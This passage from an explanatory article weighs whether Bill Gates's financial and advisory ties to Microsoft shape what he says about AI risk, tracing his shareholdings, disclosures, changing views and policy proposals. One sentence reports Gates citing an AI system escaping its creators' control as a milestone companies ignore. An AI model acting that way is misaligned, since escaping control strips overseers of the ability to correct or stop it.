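The only condition Microsoft is known to have attached was a commercial one, the $100 million revenue target. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected in a memo to the board that a total investment of $13 billion would return $92 billion.

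Gates's enthusiasm may have made Nadella more confident, and it would have been awkward to go ahead if the company's founder had still been calling the money wasted. But no email, memo or testimony made public so far shows that Gates recommended the $10 billion investment or changed its size or timing. His memo after the dinner was about how Microsoft should use the model. He had been off the board for almost three years, so he had no vote this time.

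## Whether his ties to Microsoft compromise what he says about AI

Gates has a conflict of interest when he talks about AI because his ties to Microsoft could sway his judgement. He advises the company, which earns billions of dollars from AI, and he may still own many of its shares. This doesn't mean he is biased, and even if he is, what he says may still be right. Disclosing the conflict helps readers make allowances for it but doesn't remove it.

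### What he has at stake

Gates's largest possible interest is his own Microsoft shares, and the public knows very little about them. He had the equivalent of 2.06 billion shares in September 1998, according to Bloomberg's *What If Bill Gates Hadn’t Sold His Microsoft Shares?*, but had sold most of his stock by the time he left the board in 2020. Zonebourse, a financial data site, lists him with 102,992,934 shares, or 1.39% of the company, worth $38.4 billion at the end of June 2026. IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise* cites a Forbes estimate of about $108 billion for his whole fortune. On these figures, Microsoft would make up more than a third of his wealth, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost him $3.8 billion.

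Zonebourse's number is probably out of date. The site dates it to 13 March 2026, six years after Gates left the board, so it may have carried forward the last figure he had to report as a director. An outside shareholder generally has to report a stake only if it exceeds 5%. This is why *Bill Gates Just Warned AI Will Erase Jobs* (Liverance, 2026) could report that Cascade Investment, which manages Gates's fortune, owns about 38% of the waste company Republic Services, while his Microsoft holding remains a guess. The Gates Foundation Trust also received a large block of Microsoft shares in 2022, probably from him. He could now own anything from no shares to roughly the number Zonebourse lists.

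Only a small part of even the higher figure would depend directly on OpenAI. Microsoft valued its OpenAI stake at $135 billion in October 2025, and 1.39% of that is about $1.9 billion. Most of the value of Gates's shares would depend on the rest of Microsoft's business, although AI now affects much of that too.

The trust, which holds and invests the foundation's endowment, no longer owns any Microsoft shares. HoldingsIntel, a site that compiles investors' quarterly filings, shows that the trust had 28.5 million shares in early 2025, worth $10.7 billion and about a quarter of its reported portfolio. It sold 17 million between July and September 2025 and had 7.7 million left at the end of the year. Blarkad's *GATES FOUNDATION TRUST* (2026) reproduces the filing of 15 May 2026, which lists the Microsoft position as down 100%. Liverance, using the trust's holdings on 30 September, also found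 no income from Microsoft.

The trust's filings do not cover Gates's personal shares, so they don't support IBTimes UK's headline, which describes the sale as his own exit from Microsoft. The sale also isn't good evidence of what he thinks about AI, because the foundation plans to spend all its money and close by 2045, which gives the trust an ordinary reason to sell. Daily Investor's *Billionaire Bill Gates sells Microsoft shares* notes that the foundation's staff have no influence over the trust's investments, but that rule doesn't separate Gates from them, because he is the trust's sole trustee.

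According to Fortune, the foundation and OpenAI also run Horizon 1000, a $50 million initiative to improve health care in Africa through AI. The foundation plans to give away $9 billion in 2026, and even if it paid for the whole initiative in one year, that would be about 0.6% of the budget. The money is unlikely to sway Gates, but the foundation now has a reason to want OpenAI's models to do well in clinics.

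The influence of access and friendship is harder to measure. Gates spends perhaps 10% to 15% of his time at Microsoft, has seen OpenAI's models before their release, and is by some accounts a friend of Altman's. He has worked with Nadella since 2014. Someone who values these relationships might avoid saying things that would damage them. But Gates told Nadella in 2019 that the OpenAI investment was a mistake and kept his post, so private disagreement, at least, does not seem to have hurt his position much. He also depends less on Microsoft for information than he once did. Olson (2026) reports in *Scoop* that before his 2026 campaign, Gates consulted a wide range of AI executives, researchers and safety advocates, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

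### What he has disclosed

In an essay published on 26 August 2026, Gates acknowledged that he still had deep financial ties to the technology industry, CTV News reported, and wrote that the profits from his investments would go to the foundation. He also denied that his opinions on AI came from "the potential to make money for myself", as quoted in AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026).

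In these statements, Gates admits a conflict but gives readers little help in judging its size. Neither statement includes an amount, Microsoft's name or the fact that he advises the company. The essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026) opens with his statement that he has "only had two jobs" in his life, and he describes the first, at Microsoft, in the past tense. A reader who did not know about the advisory post could easily conclude that his work there was over.

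The omission matters because the post could affect him in ways other than financially. A founder may be proud of his company and loyal to the people who run it, and giving away his profits would not change that. In his August interview with The New York Times, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Gates conceded that he might be a flawed messenger because of his wealth and his history as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. He also presented himself as an industry insider no longer driven by the profit incentives of running a company. That is true but incomplete, because he still advises the people who run Microsoft.

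It is less clear what Gates disclosed on other occasions. *My open letter to Congress about AI*, from December 2026, opens with his argument and not with a description of his interests. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) does not mention a disclosure, but reporters often leave such sentences out, so the letter may include one further down. It is also unclear whether his 2023 essays include one. A disclosure would be especially useful in the letter because its readers can pass laws that directly affect Microsoft.

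### What he has said about AI risk since 2015

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Gates said publicly that he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. That March, according to Emerj, which catalogued his remarks, he told the Boao Forum in China that his views on the risks were not very different from Musk's. He recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. The warning did Microsoft little harm, because few people then expected such systems soon and the company was not selling anything like them.

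By 2017 Gates was telling people not to panic about AI, which suited Microsoft as it built an AI business. But at about the same time he began suggesting a tax on robots that replace workers, which would have made automation more expensive for Microsoft's customers. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* notes that he has been suggesting the tax for nearly a decade.

His views were most convenient for Microsoft in 2023, when it had just announced its $10 billion investment and was putting OpenAI's models into its products. In March he called for "rules of the road" so that AI's benefits would outweigh its harms (Fortune, 2023), a much vaguer proposal than his later ones. That year he told ABC News that he opposed a pause that only some developers would observe: "You definitely want the good guys to have strong AI" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems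 with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*).

In July 2023 he published an essay arguing that AI's risks were "real but manageable". He compared the disruption to that caused by the personal computer and the internet, to which society had adapted. He also expected AI to help solve some of the problems it caused. One of his examples, according to Fortune (2023), was an Intel tool that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos made with AI.

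Gates remained enthusiastic about AI for some time. In September 2024 he told CNBC that he would found an AI company if he were starting over, and that he was encouraging young people "at Microsoft, OpenAI, wherever I find them" (The Nightly's *Bill Gates* repeats the interview). In January 2026 he still called himself an optimist. According to Business Today (2026), he wrote that misuse and job losses were "real risks that we need to do a better job managing" but did not propose specific policies.

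Seven months later he told Axios that there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" if nothing changed. He said he was speaking out because AI had improved far more than he expected, and because companies were ignoring milestones that they had once said would call for more caution, such as an AI system escaping its creators' control. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had particularly shocked him, because he knows programming better than any other subject and thought the tool was in some sense better at it than he was.

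Gates wrote in August that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but that he did not expect one. That is consistent with his objection in 2023 to a pause that rivals would ignore. But his view of the technology did change. In the December letter, he called the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading", though he had made it himself three years earlier.

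### Which of his proposals would hurt Microsoft

The August essay proposed taxes on robots and on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and companies bill by. Gates argues that an employer pays tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot at once, so the tax system favours replacing people. A token tax would raise the price of every use of a model. It would probably reduce sales of Microsoft's own AI products and of the Azure computing that OpenAI buys, so it is the clearest case of Gates arguing against Microsoft's interests.

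He also wanted to keep some jobs for people and to make safety reviews compulsory for any system that could help someone design a new pathogen. He scorned the voluntary measures the White House and the industry were working on: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!"

The letter to Congress is more mixed. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the letter's seven steps, and what Microsoft sells gives a rough idea of how each would affect the company.

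| Step in the letter | Likely effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers and their staff use AI in their own work | Gain, from more government demand for AI |
| Funded trials of AI in public services, with human help kept | Gain, for the same reason |
| One executive-branch office to direct AI policy | Unclear: more oversight, but more consistent rules |
| Better tracking of the job market, retraining, tax rules that favour employment | Loss, because automation would save customers less |
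| Safety evaluations before release, powers for regulators, incident reporting | Mixed: delays and costs, but also limits on some competitors |
| Federal standards for AI companions that children use | Probably small |
| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats | Gain, because Microsoft sells security software |

The letter seems milder on tax than the essay. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, says the letter urges lawmakers to consider tax changes that encourage employment, and neither Marsano nor Fried mentions a token tax.

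The safety step could help Microsoft by protecting OpenAI from some cheaper competition. According to Fried, Gates wants to prohibit companies from releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove the safeguards. This would mainly affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which compete with the models OpenAI sells. There is still a good safety argument for the ban, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

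Compulsory evaluations can favour large companies too, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can absorb the cost of testing and paperwork more easily than a new one can. Gates wrote in the letter that he agreed with recent proposals by Amodei and by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, so leading developers can accept his safety agenda. That does not mean he is acting for them, since people who worry about dangerous models can want the same rule as companies that make expensive models, but for different reasons.

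### Whether the record shows bias

Gates has had ties to Microsoft throughout, so the ties alone cannot explain why he was worried in 2015, reassuring in 2023 and alarmed in 2026. But a sceptic could argue that he was reassuring when he had the most at stake and alarmed once he had less. Microsoft had no investment in OpenAI in 2015. By 2023 it had committed $13 billion, and its shares had recently made up about 27% of the trust's portfolio. By August 2026 the trust had sold all of those shares.

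The timing does not fit well with the theory that Gates's ties to Microsoft shape what he says about AI. He was already telling people not to panic two years before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. Microsoft also had far more to lose from new AI taxes in August 2026 than in 2023, because OpenAI had become one of its largest sources of revenue. The theory would be stronger if Gates had sold his personal shares shortly before he changed his message, but there is no public record of whether or when he sold them.

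A simpler explanation for Gates's reassurance in 2023 is that he may have underestimated AI's progress and therefore thought its risks manageable. He had underestimated AI before, when he argued against the OpenAI deal in 2019 and when he expected the biology test to take years. Microsoft's interests could explain what he said in 2023, but they would hardly explain why he opposed its investment in 2019.

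His choice of targets gives somewhat better grounds for suspicion. In the August interview he accused technology executives of hiding their fears to protect "the next trillion dollars we’re trying to raise". He did not criticise Microsoft by name, although it was racing to sell AI to businesses, and he said that companies were only responding to market incentives. Yet he did name industry leaders to Axios when crediting them with private concerns. He may have kept his criticism general out of loyalty to Microsoft, but he may also have done so because he wants to persuade these leaders, and he was equally careful with companies he does not advise.

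Gates may also have a motive to warn about AI even if doing so hurts Microsoft. People he has spoken to told Olson that his campaign was a "comeback tour" to repair a reputation damaged by his association with Jeffrey Epstein, which he called a "huge mistake" when Axios asked about his credibility (Fried (2026), in *Gates confronts the Epstein questions hanging over his AI push*). A dramatic warning might serve that purpose better than a cautious one.

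### His wealth, his critics and his arguments

Drew Gillis made a different complaint in the AV Club article. People without great wealth had been warning about AI for years, he wrote, and "Finally, a wealthy person has written a nearly 6,000-word blog post". Gillis still thought Gates's ideas were fairly decent. Gates has acknowledged his advantage, telling one person he consulted, "I can reach CEOs on this better than you can," according to Olson. Olson's sources also said Gates was considering a major use of his resources.

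This is a fair objection to the amount of influence he has. In his August essay Gates argued that AI companies should not lead the response to AI because "in a democratic society it's not their role to decide these things". The same argument could apply to a billionaire who can telephone those companies' chief executives. But Gates would have nearly as much influence if he gave up his post and sold any Microsoft shares he has left, so this problem is mostly separate from his ties to the company.

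The main defence of Gates's independence is his own statement that he is giving his fortune away. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Bloomberg Billionaires Index cut its estimate of his wealth by $51 billion, to $124 billion, to reflect his philanthropy. His giving makes personal greed an unlikely motive, but it does not remove his interest in Microsoft's share price. If any shares he still owns rose, they would pay for more vaccines and schools, and he could care about that a great deal.

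Gates's best-known critics have mostly argued that his proposals are wrong. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News that Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". Etzioni supports a tax on robots that replace workers but thinks a token tax would measure how much work a model does instead of how many people lose their jobs. It might also push customers towards Chinese models. If so, the tax would reduce Microsoft's sales without helping many workers, which would make it a bad idea but not a way to protect Microsoft. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with Gates's plan, according to Fortune, but Nvidia has its own conflict of interest because it sells the chips that process the tokens.

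Gates's independence matters less when he makes a tax proposal, which anyone can assess without trusting him, than when he reports things that other people cannot check. The most important example is his claim, based on his access to industry leaders, that they are much more worried in private than in public. The claim is unwelcome to Microsoft and the rest of the industry, which makes it more believable than an assurance from Gates that everything was under control.
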